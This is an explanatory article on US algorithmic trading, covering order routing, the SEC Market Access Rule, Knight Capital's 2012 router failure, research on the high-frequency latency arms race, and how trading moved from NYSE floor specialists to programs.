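# The speed race in algorithmic trading and the controls on market access: Knight Capital and the SEC's Rule 15c3-5

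## How an electronic stock order reaches the market

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of securities by computer programs that decide the timing, price, size or destination of orders. Such programs now handle most US stock trading, and the firms that run them compete partly on latency, the delay between an event, such as a price change, and the arrival of a trader's order at the exchange. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually known as the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to run automated checks on orders before they reach a market. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker already subject to the rule, sent millions of orders by mistake in about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes.

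Stock exchanges deal only with their members, which are broker-dealers, so an investor has to place an order through one. Broker-dealers are firms registered in the US to trade securities for customers, for themselves or for both. An individual might place the order by tapping a button in an app, while a pension fund might pass a large order to a trading desk. The broker-dealer's systems record the order and confirm that the customer can pay for it. A program called the router then chooses where to send it. The order travels over a network connection to the exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, and a report of any trade comes back the same way.

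Market access is the ability to send orders directly to an exchange as a member, or to an alternative trading system (ATS) as a subscriber. An ATS matches buyers and sellers much as an exchange does, usually without showing their orders to the public. In January 2026, 1,041 broker-dealers took in orders that ended up on an exchange, but only 213 sent any orders to an exchange themselves. The rest relied on another broker to send them. These counts come from the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a proposal to change the rules on how orders move between markets.

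Many small orders never reach an exchange. Brokers that serve individual investors send most orders that can trade at once to wholesalers, dealers that usually fill the orders from their own holdings. The SEC cites research by Robert Battalio and Robert Jennings in which wholesalers filled 87% of such orders entirely this way. Wholesalers often pay brokers for these orders because an individual investor is less likely than a professional trader to know something about the next price move. Knight took orders from large retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade and routed them to exchanges, the AP (2013) reported.

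### The order book

For every stock it trades, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the orders that have arrived and not yet traded. These are limit orders, each of which states the worst price its sender will accept. An order to buy is a bid and an order to sell is an offer. Suppose the book for one stock looks like this:

| Shares bid for | Price | Shares offered |
|---:|:---:|:---|
| | $10.05 | 600 |
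| | $10.03 | 400 |
| | $10.02 | 200 |
| 300 | $10.00 | |
| 500 | $9.99 | |

The best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, so the spread, the gap between them, is two cents. A customer sends a market order to buy 300 shares, which is an instruction to trade at whatever prices are available. The customer gets 200 shares at $10.02 and the other 100 at $10.03, an average of a little over $10.023, and the best offer is now $10.03. If the customer had instead sent a limit order to buy 300 shares at no more than $10.02, the customer would have bought the 200 shares offered at that price, and the order for the remaining 100 would have stayed in the book as the new best bid.

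Orders at the same price form a queue, and on most US exchanges the displayed order that arrived first trades first. If the 300 shares bid for at $10.00 consist of an early order for 100 and a later one for 200, someone who sells 100 shares will trade only with the early order. An order at the back of the queue is at a disadvantage because it tends to trade only when there is enough selling to fill everything ahead of it, which is often just before the price falls.

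Some of the orders in the book belong to market makers, firms that post bids and offers at the same time and earn the spread. A market maker that buys 100 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.02 makes $2 before fees. It can lose money when its prices go out of date. If news makes the stock worth $10.10, the first buyer to take the offer of 200 shares at $10.02 gains $16 at the market maker's expense. The market maker can send a cancellation, a message that withdraws the order, but it must reach the matching engine before the buyer's order does. Trading against the outdated price before the market maker can cancel is called latency arbitrage. Cancellations can make up a substantial share of the messages exchanges receive.

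### Why orders need a router

The example has one order book, but a US stock has many, on competing venues, and the best price may be on any of them. *Let's NMS with Texas*, in the *University of Chicago Business Law Review*, traces the spread of orders across several venues to growing trading volume and changing technology in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1975 Congress charged the SEC with building a national market system in which exchanges would compete with each other and with other kinds of venue.

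Eight exchanges traded US-listed stocks in 2005. The SEC counted 17 in June 2026, along with 33 ATSs. *Y'all Street is here* (Saldana, 2026) reports that the Texas Stock Exchange joined them in July, at first with only five securities. In 2005 one exchange handled roughly 80% of the trading in stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange. By January 2026 the three largest exchanges together handled just over 30% of the dollar volume in all stocks, and ten of the other fourteen handled under 1% each. About half of all shares traded off exchanges.

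The SEC now regards Rule 611, which it adopted in 2005, as one cause of the growth in exchanges. The rule generally forbids a venue to execute an order at a price worse than the best price displayed at another exchange. If one exchange offers shares at $10.01, a second may not sell them to a customer at $10.02. It has to cancel the order or pass it on, unless an exception applies. This gives brokers a reason to connect to even a small exchange, since it may have the best price. Another cause is the formula for dividing market data revenue. Exchanges received more than $300 million under it in 2024, and it rewards them for quoting as well as for trading.

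In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611. The rule was still in force in October, when Gayed (2026) reported in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* that a senior SEC official expected a decision in the first quarter of 2027. Brokers would still need routers without the rule, because they have a separate legal duty to seek the best terms reasonably available for their customers and because the shares they need may be spread across exchanges. In the SEC's example, two exchanges each have 100 shares available and there are none anywhere else, so a broker who has to buy 200 shares must reach both.

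The problem is harder for large investors. A fund that wants 50,000 shares will usually find far fewer at the best prices on all the exchanges combined, and if it reveals the full size of its order, the price will rise. The broker's programs therefore split the full order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders and send them at different times to different venues. Even then, the first child order to trade may alert other traders, who can withdraw their offers at other venues before the next one arrives. The exchanges' computers are at three sites in New Jersey (Mahwah, Carteret and Secaucus), and a signal takes roughly 143 to 304 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel between sites by optical fibre, which is long enough for a fast firm to react.

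Besides choosing a destination, a router must therefore track how many shares the customer still wants, which child orders are still waiting in an order book, and which have traded. If its records are wrong, it can keep buying after the customer's order is complete.

### Where a check can stop an order

A pre-trade control is an automated check that can reject an order before it reaches the market. The customer's own software can refuse an order that is obviously too large. The broker-dealer can test the parent order on arrival, for example against the customer's credit or the current price, and can test each child order again as it leaves the router. The exchange can apply its own limits before accepting an order. After a trade, firms can still monitor their activity through "drop copy" connections, which send them copies of their order and trade reports in real time, but a check at that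 stage can only prevent further trades.

Where a check sits in an order's path affects which mistakes it can catch. For example, a router that miscounts executed shares might keep sending child orders of 100 shares each after a parent order for 1,000 shares has been filled. The parent order was sensible and passed its check, and each child order would pass too, because it is small and sensibly priced. To catch the fault, a control has to compare the child orders' total with the parent order or measure the firm's whole position against a preset limit. An exchange is badly placed to do either because it receives only the orders sent to it, not those the firm sent to its competitors.

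The broker-dealer with market access is therefore the natural place to check total exposure, and the SEC put the obligation there. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies to firms that can trade directly on an exchange or ATS, including those that let customers trade through their access. With direct market access, a customer sends orders through the broker's trading systems. With sponsored access, the customer's orders bypass those systems and go straight to the exchange, but still carry the broker's identification. Before the rule, some brokers allowed sponsored access without applying any checks of their own, which traders called unfiltered or naked access.

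Fairly few brokers handle most of the trading on the exchanges. The SEC estimates that a broker pays about $5.7 million a year to connect to every exchange and get the market data needed to use those connections. In January 2026, 18 broker-dealers sent orders to all 17 exchanges, and they accounted for 59% of the dollar volume traded there. A weak control at one of these firms can cause damage across the whole market.

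### Kinds of automated trading

High-frequency trading (HFT) is a narrower term than algorithmic trading, though people often use the two interchangeably. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) observes that HFT has no precise legal definition and that many people treat it as a subset of algorithmic trading. Here it means algorithmic trading that depends on very low latency, many orders and short holding periods. An example is a market maker's program that revises its bids and offers thousands of times an hour and is designed to end the day holding no shares. A program that spends a day buying shares for a pension fund, which may keep them for ten years, is algorithmic trading but not HFT.

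Whose money a program trades matters just as much. A customer order router carries out a customer's decision to buy or sell, and its task ends when the parent order is filled. A proprietary strategy trades the firm's own money and determines, within limits set by its designers, whether to trade at all. Speed does not distinguish the two, because a router may also need to be very fast.

The distinction also does not protect a broker from losses on customer business. A customer who ordered 1,000 shares has to pay for only 1,000. If the router buys 50,000, the broker owns the other 49,000 and bears any loss on them, although nobody at the firm decided to take that risk. The program at the centre of Knight's failure was a router, which Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes as a system that received parent orders from Knight's trading platform and sent child orders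 into the market. It is therefore misleading to call the episode a high-frequency strategy gone wrong. The Market Access Rule applies to a broker-dealer's trades for its own account as well as to its customers' orders, as Cadwalader's *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets* (2010) explains.

### The order of events

Accounts of this period often present the rule as a response to Knight's loss. The dates run the other way:

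- **13 January 2010.** The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule. Some sources give 19 January, the date of the formal release, or 26 January, when it appeared in the *Federal Register*; a legal note on Mondaq sets out all three dates.
- **6 May 2010.** In the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.
- **3 November 2010.** The SEC adopted the rule. Its guide for small firms, the SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, gives the reason as the risks of automated, rapid electronic trading.
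- **14 July 2011.** Most of the rule began to apply. Brokers had until 30 November 2011 to put in place the limits on credit and capital, and to bring bonds and other fixed-income securities under the rule, according to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2011).
- **1 August 2012.** Knight's router failed.
- **16 October 2013.** Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had violated the rule. This was the first case that the agency brought under it, as the SEC (2013) announced.

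The SEC proposed the rule almost four months before the Flash Crash, so the crash cannot have prompted it either. Every part of the rule had applied for eight months when Knight's router failed. Knight almost certainly knew about the issue, because its parent company had commissioned a paper on market structure, *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, whose authors kept full editorial control. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* warned of poorly capitalised brokers that gave electronic traders market access without adequate real-time controls, and it supported the SEC's proposal.

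## How the race for speed works

In latency arbitrage, traders race to hit a market maker's outdated quote before the market maker cancels it. The standard economic account is *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015), which argues that trading firms spend heavily to save thousandths or millionths of a second because of the way exchanges process orders. An exchange accepts messages at any moment and handles them one at a time. Even if several firms learn the same fact at the same instant and respond with identical equipment, the exchange must still process one message first, and the firm that sent it makes money.

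In 1985, Albert Kyle modelled how market makers lose to traders with private information, as did Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. Budish and colleagues added that market makers also lose when the information is public and everybody understands it.

### The market maker and its rivals

The model has one security and a public signal that always equals its true value. Investors arrive at random, and each wants to buy or sell one share immediately. There are also *N* trading firms, which watch the signal and want only to make a profit. Events run as follows:

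1. One of the firms acts as market maker. It posts a bid and an offer for one share each, at equal distances below and above the signal.
2. If an investor arrives, the investor trades at one of these prices and in effect pays the market maker half the spread.
3. If the signal jumps by more than half the spread, one of the two quotes is now out of date. The market maker sends a cancellation, and each of the other *N* − 1 firms sends an order to trade against the old quote.
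4. The messages arrive together and the exchange processes them in random order. The cancellation comes first with probability 1/*N*. Otherwise a rival trades at the old price, which traders call sniping.

Let *a* be the number of investors who trade in a day, *j* the number of jumps and *s* the spread. Let *L* be the average amount by which a jump exceeds half the spread, counting smaller jumps as zero. Each firm spends *c* a day on speed. Their expected daily profits are:

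- market maker: *a* × *s*/2 − *j* × *L* × (*N* − 1)/*N* − *c*
- each rival: *j* × *L*/*N* − *c*

A firm can choose either role, so in equilibrium both must pay equally well. Setting the two lines equal gives the condition that determines the spread:

*a* × *s*/2 = *j* × *L*

The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is the total prize from outdated quotes. Both *N* and *c* have dropped out, so the spread is the same whether five firms compete or fifty, and whether their equipment responds in milliseconds or microseconds.

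If new firms can enter freely, they will do so until none makes a profit, which happens when *j* × *L* = *N* × *c*. Together, the two conditions mean that everything investors pay through the spread is spent on speed.

### An example with five firms

Suppose that five equally fast firms compete, one of them the market maker, that every jump is 5 cents and that half the spread is 1 cent. The market maker loses 4 cents a share if a rival reaches its outdated quote first, which happens with probability 4/5. It therefore expects to lose 3.2 cents a share per jump, which it has to recover from investors.

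The market maker needs slightly more than this. Each rival expects to make 0.8 cents per jump (a one-in-five chance of 4 cents), and the market maker would switch to sniping if it earned less. It must therefore take in 4 cents from investors per jump, so four investors must trade between jumps at 1 cent each. With only two investors per jump, half the spread would have to rise to about 1.67 cents.

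Now let one rival become slightly faster than the rest. It wins every race, so its expected gain rises from 0.8 cents to 4 cents, and the other four firms make nothing. If it is the market maker that becomes faster, it always cancels in time and saves the 3.2 cents it used to lose. In either role, being fastest is worth an extra 3.2 cents per jump. Suppose the faster equipment costs 0.5 cents per jump:

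| Firms that buy it | Profit of each buyer (cents per jump) | Profit of each other firm (cents per jump) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.8 |
| One | 3.5 | 0 |
| All five | 0.3 | – |

A firm does better by buying if its rivals have not bought, and also if they all have, because it then earns 0.3 cents instead of nothing. So all five buy, and each ends up 0.5 cents worse off than if none had. In this prisoner's dilemma, all five would benefit from an agreement to stay slow, but any one of them could gain by breaking it. The 0.3-cent profit would also attract new firms, until eight were each spending 0.5 cents to compete for the same 4 cents.

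The purchases don't benefit investors, who pay the same spread as before. The race also continues, because each firm faces the same choice when the equipment next improves.

### Chicago futures and New York funds

Budish and colleagues tested their explanation on two securities that follow the S&P 500 share index: the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago, and SPY, an exchange-traded fund traded on the New York exchanges' computers. Their prices move almost in step over an hour or a day, but hardly move together over a millisecond, because one price changes before the other. Before the second price changes, a trader can buy the cheaper security and sell the more expensive one.

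From 2005 to 2011 the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. The median profit barely changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility and did not steadily decline. Competition made firms faster, as the model predicts, but did not shrink the profit the way it would be expected to in most businesses.

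Budish and colleagues estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year. That figure isn't a sound basis for estimating the total value of all such trades, because nobody can list every pair of related securities or tell which price gaps a trader could have exploited.

The race often starts in Chicago, where the E-mini future is traded. Traders told the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that news about the overall value of US shares usually affects the price of the E-mini a fraction of a second before it affects the prices of the shares themselves. In *Be grateful for drizzle*, MacKenzie (2014) suggests that this is because of leverage. A trader can take a large position in futures with a modest deposit, so anyone who expects the market to move will tend to trade futures first.

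### Cables, towers and chips

The older cables between Chicago and New York followed railway lines and went around mountains. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a nearly straight one, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, cites this privately built $300 million link as an example of how much firms will invest. The cable's advantage did not last, because light travels through glass fibre at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, while radio signals travel through air at over 99.9 percent of the vacuum speed. Chains of microwave towers soon cut the round trip to 10 milliseconds and, by the time Budish and colleagues published, to 8.1.

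Microwave links have less capacity than fibre, so firms send only the most useful data over them. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange opened a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, in 2012, and the fastest path from there to northern New Jersey is the shortest line over the earth's surface. By 2014 there was no space left to rent on the towers closest to that line, and MacKenzie thought it unlikely that anyone would easily beat McKay Brothers, which had the fastest link.

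For the shorter trips between exchanges in New Jersey, firms used millimetre waves, which carry more data than microwaves but tend to fail in heavy rain. One supplier, Anova Technologies, began adding lasers, for which the main problem is fog. MacKenzie found these prices and delays for links to Nasdaq's data centre in Carteret:

| Link from | One-way delay (microseconds) | Monthly price per firm |
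|---|---:|---:|
| Secaucus (Direct Edge) | 101 | $7,500 |
| Weehawken (BATS) | 105 | $7,500 |
| Mahwah (New York Stock Exchange), planned | 190 | $10,000 |

The delay inside an exchange's building matters as well. Trading firms therefore rent space for their own computers next to the matching engine, an arrangement called co-location. In 2014 a rack holding 30 to 40 computers cost between $1,500 and $15,000 a month, and a large firm's locked cage could easily cost over $1 million a year. The exchange's fastest data feed cost extra, at $10,000 a month in Chicago and often more elsewhere. Some exchanges charged higher rents for a position closer to the engine. The Chicago exchange instead coiled the cables of nearby customers so that every customer's cable was the same length. Small differences in length matter because firms now measure time in nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and light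 travels only 30 centimetres in one, according to a notice from the IFoA, the British actuaries' professional body, for a talk by MacKenzie.

To react faster, firms also moved trading rules from ordinary software to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits an engineer can configure for a single task. Engineers who can program them well are scarce and expensive, according to an article in the online magazine Berfrois. Firms have also revived shortwave radio, which is unreliable and carries little data but is faster than fibre. In April 2021 there were reports of dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia.

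Much of this spending goes to exchanges and network suppliers, so they have an interest in the race too. Firms that never snipe also spend on speed. A market maker needs the same links to cancel its quotes in time, and a bank carrying out a pension fund's order may rent space in the same building.

### Finding the losers

Earlier studies had not measured latency arbitrage across a whole market, largely because the usual data, taken from exchanges' order books, omit failed attempts to trade or cancel. A firm trying to snipe usually sends an immediate-or-cancel order, which expires without changing the book if it arrives too late to trade. A market maker's late cancellation also leaves the book unchanged, because the order it was meant to withdraw has already traded. The book therefore shows an ordinary trade, with no sign that anyone else was competing for it.

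But the exchange does tell each loser that its message failed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used those replies to find the races. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of them worked, had used its legal powers to obtain every message between the London Stock Exchange and its participants for the 350 largest UK-listed companies. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock had stamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's system, after which the sender can no longer speed it up.

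They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
- At least one of them was trying to trade, while the others could be trying either to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived at practically the same time.

The last condition needs a precise meaning, since no two messages arrive at exactly the same time. Aquilina and colleagues asked whether the second sender could have been reacting to the first. They took the time the exchange needed to process the first message and report the result, then added 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction they observed from any trader. If the second message arrived within this window, its sender must have been responding to something else, presumably the same news as the first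 sender. The window averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

A typical stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day. If messages had arrived at random, two that might have formed a race would have fallen within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day, so coincidence cannot explain the number of races.

### What the races cost

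There was about one race per minute in each large stock. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average was 79 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but won because it happened to pass through the exchange's computers more quickly. In a typical FTSE 100 stock, the day's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds but accounted for 22% of trading by value.

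Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for about 85% of the losses, as the model implies for firms of nearly equal speed. Snipers won about 90% of races, and market makers cancelling their quotes won only 10%. Four of the six firms took about five times as much liquidity in races as they supplied through their own quotes, while the other two supplied more than they took.

Participants outside the top six posted 58% of the quotes that traded in races, by value. The original model has only fast market makers, but Aquilina and colleagues show that slow ones can also survive in it. In the five-firm example, a slow market maker would break even, losing the full 4 cents at every jump and collecting 4 cents from investors between jumps. The slower London firms may have been in a similar position. They made a little on ordinary trades and lost on races, and they tried to cancel in only about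 8% of the races that involved their quotes.

The average race was worth only about £2, or roughly half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can change). Aquilina and colleagues calculated this by comparing the race price with the midpoint between the best bid and offer ten seconds later. They then divided the total value of all races by the value of all trading to get what they call the latency arbitrage tax. It was 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about £42,000 for every £1 billion traded.

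The tax is small relative to the sums traded but less so relative to the cost of trading. Measured only against trades outside races, it was 0.53 basis points, while investors paid a little over 3 basis points in half-spreads. Aquilina and colleagues conclude from this ratio that trading costs would fall by about 17% in a market without latency arbitrage, such as one that replaced continuous trading with frequent auctions. The calculation relies on the equilibrium condition above. Market makers would no longer need to recover losses on public news, although they would still lose to traders with private information.

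The prize for winning races in UK shares was roughly £60 million a year. Applying the same rate to the value of share trading worldwide in 2018 gave $4.8 billion, which is often quoted as about $5 billion a year. For 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy trading and large price swings, the estimate was between $6.5 billion and $7 billion.

### How much weight the global estimate can bear

The British figure comes from direct observation, but the global one assumes that other stock markets resemble London's in 2015. Aquilina and colleagues did not adjust for differences between countries in how many exchanges compete, how far apart they are or how much exchange-traded funds are used. Some exchanges included their opening and closing auctions in the trading totals, which would make the estimate too high. But the estimate leaves out private trading venues, as well as futures, currencies and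 government bonds. The true total could be well above or below $5 billion.

The definition of a race matters a good deal too. Under a longer window, more messages count as simultaneous:

| Window for a race | Share of trading value in races | Latency arbitrage tax (basis points) | Estimated fall in trading costs without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 100 microseconds | 13% | 0.26 | 9% |
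| Main method (about 200 on average) | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

The lowest and highest of these rates give worldwide totals of $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion for 2018. A short window misses races between firms whose speeds differ, while a long one may include a trader who reacted to the first trade rather than to the news behind it. No window can capture a firm that sent no message because it saw it was too late.

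Some races do not fit the theory neatly. The winner would have lost money in 29% of races, measured ten seconds afterwards. The estimate already subtracts these losses, but they suggest that firms often race on signals that are only probably right. About 12% of races followed a change in the stock's own order book that may have carried no news, such as a large investor's program posting an unusually attractive price.

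The $5 billion is the prize before firms pay for cables, chips, rent and engineers, so their profit is smaller. Aquilina and colleagues also assume that a winner can later close its position at the midpoint price, without paying the spread. They defend this assumption by arguing that firms that snipe often post quotes as well, but a firm that had to pay the spread would keep less.

High-frequency traders have disputed that the problem is significant. In 2016 Bill Harts, who ran their lobby group, the Modern Markets Initiative, called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. The London data are hard to reconcile with his claim, at least for the share of trading that takes place in races. They also give little support to the claim that the market robs ordinary savers. Aquilina and colleagues themselves say that a cost of half a basis point should not affect anyone's retirement plans. It matters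 more to large funds, which trade in much greater volume.

### Automation made trading cheaper

Investors were not necessarily better off with human market makers. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld reported in a 2011 article that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, particularly in large stocks. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange had begun to publish its best quotes automatically, a few stocks at a time, which made algorithmic trading easier in some stocks before others. The researchers used these staggered dates to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes in the market. One likely reason for the narrower spreads is that a program can revise its quotes as soon as conditions change, so it runs less risk in offering a good price.

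Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the straight cable to Chicago and the microwave towers were built. The fall is therefore mainly evidence for the benefit of replacing people with programs, and it provides little evidence about the value of making those programs a few microseconds faster.

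## How competition moved decisions from people to programs

Most of the fall in trading costs came while programs were taking over work from people. A common explanation is that competition forced the change, because firms that kept people in charge of their orders would lose business to firms that used programs. This explanation fits market making and arbitrage in large stocks well, but other kinds of trading less so. Regulators also strongly influenced when the change came.

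Each stock on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a specialist, a broker-dealer that handled the orders other brokers brought to it and had to trade for its own account when there were too few buyers or sellers. In Blue Mountain Eagle's *Why the NYSE Trading Floor Is a Lot Quieter These Days* (2023), the exchange's archivist, Pete Asch, says about 5,000 people worked on the floor at its peak. Of these, 1,366 were members with a licence to trade, and the rest supported them. Asch traces the pressure for efficiency to 1975, when fixed commissions ended and discount brokers appeared.

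Nasdaq had no trading floor. Its market makers posted quotes electronically and increasingly had to compete with electronic communication networks (ECNs), which matched customers' orders by computer. SEC rules adopted in 1996 helped ECNs grow by requiring dealers to display any customer order that beat their own quotes, according to *Securities Markets* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

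### Penny prices

Until early 2001, most US share prices moved in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. The SEC then had the markets switch to decimal prices, which reduced the smallest step to one cent. A dealer who bought and resold 1,000 shares at the narrowest possible spread earned $62.50 before the change and $10 after it. Traders could also now get ahead of a dealer's bid by offering one cent more instead of 6.25. Dealers earned less on each share and had more prices to watch.

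Trades became smaller too, partly because large investors split up their orders. GAO collected these figures:

| | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---:|---:|
| NYSE specialists' revenue | $2.14 billion | $0.90 billion |
| Trades on the NYSE | 221 million | 933 million |
| Average NYSE trade | 1,187 shares | 393 shares |
| NYSE member firms' revenue from making markets on Nasdaq | $8.99 billion | $2.46 billion |
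| Firms making markets on Nasdaq | 491 | 258 |

The specialists' revenue averaged $9.67 per trade in 2000 and 97 cents in 2004. Few businesses could keep paying people to handle each trade after such a drop. The number of specialist firms at the NYSE fell from 25 in 1999 to seven in 2004.

Decimal prices were one of several causes. Share prices fell for almost three years from March 2000, which reduced the whole industry's income. Electronic trading also undercut the dealers. A traditional broker charged about 5 cents a share to carry out an order, while an ECN charged 1 to 3 cents and brokers charged about 1 cent to pass on orders from customers' algorithms.

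Firms responded by automating. One market maker told GAO that it had installed software to update its quotes in many stocks at once when the market moved, so that the same number of people or fewer could cover more stocks. Most of the brokers that GAO interviewed employed fewer human traders in 2004 than before 2001. Yet the average number of market makers in each of the 100 busiest Nasdaq stocks rose from 23 in 1999 to 63 in 2004, because the surviving firms covered more stocks and so faced more competitors in each.

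### How the NYSE floor lost its protection

Penny prices hurt the NYSE's specialists but did not remove them. In January 2005 the exchange still handled 79.1% of the trading in its own listed stocks, although it took an average of 10.1 seconds to fill a small order. An old rule helped the exchange by discouraging other markets from trading at a worse price than its quote, even though no one could trade at that quote until a person on the floor responded.

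The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) ended this advantage. Its Rule 611 bars a market from trading at a worse price than another exchange's quote only if that quote is "immediately and automatically accessible". If a specialist offered shares by hand at $10.01, a rival market could now fill a buy order at $10.02 without waiting for the specialist to respond.

The NYSE began to offer fully automated access to its quotes in October 2006. Louis Pastina, who ran the project, said during an earlier trial that specialists were at a disadvantage because they had to respond by keyboard. He estimated in The New York Sun's *Floor Brokers Are Braced For Change* that together they made 40 million keystrokes a day, or as many as three a second each. As the new system spread, specialists' keystrokes fell by 65%. Pastina accepted that this could mean cutting the number of specialists by two-thirds, the NZ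 Herald reported, and one specialist firm, LaBranche, was already planning job cuts.

Even after automating, the New York Stock Exchange kept losing business. By October 2009 its share of trading in the stocks it listed had fallen to 25.1%, though it now filled a small order in 0.7 seconds, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). About 1,500 people worked on its trading floor in May 2010, half as many as a decade earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010). In 2023 Asch counted 300 members, down from 1,366 earlier.

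The SEC called technology a primary driver of the move to automated trading and Regulation NMS an important impetus for the NYSE's part in it. Comparing Nasdaq with the NYSE helps to separate these causes. Trading in Nasdaq stocks had already been highly automated, and spread across many competing venues, for more than a decade. Electronic rivals achieved this with help from the 1996 rules but without a rule that put manual quotes at a disadvantage. The same technology was available for NYSE stocks, but trading in them stayed mainly manual until the rules changed.

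Competition was strong enough to displace manual quotes, but regulators had shielded the NYSE from much of it. Regulation NMS removed a protection that had let the exchange put off replacing specialists with programs, though it did not require the replacement. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor, and two co-authors had already argued in a 1993 book that the exchange was delaying its adoption of technology, and Siegel blamed the conflicting interests of its members. When the NYSE agreed to merge with the electronic exchange Archipelago, Siegel told Knowledge at Wharton that a move into electronic trading was probably inevitable.

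Siegel added that scandals at the NYSE may have hastened the move. Specialist firms recorded about $147 million in fines for trading violations in 2003 and $109 million in 2004. Some customers may have wanted an electronic market both for its speed and because they distrusted the people on the floor.

### When nobody has time to approve an order

A person who has to approve an order must at least notice it and press a button. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured how long this takes. They asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average was 213 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) after subtracting the delay in the equipment. This is a generous benchmark, because the volunteers had no price to read and no decision to make. The other times below come from the studies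 of Chicago–New York arbitrage and London races by Budish, Aquilina and their colleagues:

| | Milliseconds |
|---|---:|
| A person sees a shape and presses a button | 213 |
| Median Chicago–New York arbitrage opportunity, 2005 | 97 |
| Median Chicago–New York arbitrage opportunity, 2011 | 7 |
| Longest window allowed for a London race, 2015 | 0.5 |
| Average winning margin in a London race, 2015 | 0.079 |

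In 2005, five years before the straight cable opened, the typical trading opportunity between Chicago and New York was already too short for a person to act on. People had already lost that trade to programs, and the later spending on cables and microwave towers made some programs faster than others.

The number of decisions is as much of an obstacle to human approval as the time available for each. One large broker in the GAO report expanded its market making from 500 stocks to more than 1,500. Updating every quote once a second would require more than 1,500 approvals a second. While a change waited for approval, the old quote would stay exposed to faster traders, which would cost the firm money.

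Unlike latency arbitrage, which cannot be done manually, other strategies leave plenty of time for a person to approve each order. Suppose a fund buys 50,000 shares over a full trading day in pieces of 268 shares, the average trade size in NYSE-listed stocks in 2009. That makes about 187 child orders, or one every two minutes. A trader could approve each of them, but the fund would have little reason to pay for that if a program could do the job for less.

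Trading can also move too fast for people to intervene after something has gone wrong. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) reports many sudden crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds in stock prices from 2006 to 2011. A person might manage to press a button in that time but could hardly work out what was happening. *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, by Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), gives liquidity (how easily shares can be traded without moving the price) a dominant role in such events, so they should not be attributed to speed alone.

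### The work people kept

People stopped approving individual orders but went on making decisions about the programs that sent them. An essay on the computerisation of trading published by O'Reilly describes the modern trader as someone who "builds or configures machines that operate in the financial markets". The essay also points out that pit traders, who had dealt by shouting and hand signals, lost to other traders who used computers, and not to computers acting by themselves. Several tasks remained with people:

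- They design a strategy, choose the data it uses and test it before it trades.
- They set limits on the size of its orders and on how much money it can put at risk.
- They monitor its trades and positions while it runs.
- They shut it down if it misbehaves, for example with a kill switch, a control that stops a system from sending orders and may cancel those outstanding.
- They deal with cases that the program cannot handle.

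When the NYSE temporarily closed its floor in 2020, its executive Michael Blaugrund said that human market makers would not be there to step in if an algorithm failed to open a stock in the opening auction. Markets Media's *Trading Loses Color* adds that floor traders passed on informal information about how easily a large order might trade, which computers did not supply in the same form.

Setting limits in advance, monitoring a program and shutting it down do not give people equal control. A preset limit can stop an order at the program's own speed if somebody has foreseen the problem and chosen a sensible number. Monitoring and shutdown depend on how quickly a person reacts. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second and the person watching it needs ten seconds to notice and react, 10,000 orders will have gone out. But Knight's router ran for about 45 minutes, so the speed of its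 trading alone cannot explain why nobody stopped it sooner.

### Profit depends on rank

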